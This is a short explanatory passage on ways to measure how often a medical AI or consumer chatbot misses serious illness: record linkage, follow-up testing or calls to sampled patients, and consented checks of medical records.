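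Most of the cost of linking records is for setting up the system and protecting patients' privacy, and adding each patient after that costs little. But linking records reveals errors only for diseases that soon lead to another hospital visit or a recorded death. It would not find a mild stroke that nobody ever diagnosed, or reveal a slow-growing cancer in time to help.

The most direct method is to test some of the patients the AI has cleared. In the example of the 1,000 dizzy patients, the hospital would need about 45 MRI scans to find one missed stroke. That may be acceptable for a limited study of a dangerous disease, but not as permanent routine. Doctors could not justify an invasive test such as a biopsy for this purpose. For less serious conditions, staff could phone a random sample of patients after two weeks, as researchers did in the Kenyan trial.

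The developer of a consumer chatbot has users' conversations but usually doesn't know their medical outcomes. It could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor found. Users who had died could not answer, and those who were seriously ill would be less likely to, so the developer would also need permission to check some users' medical records.
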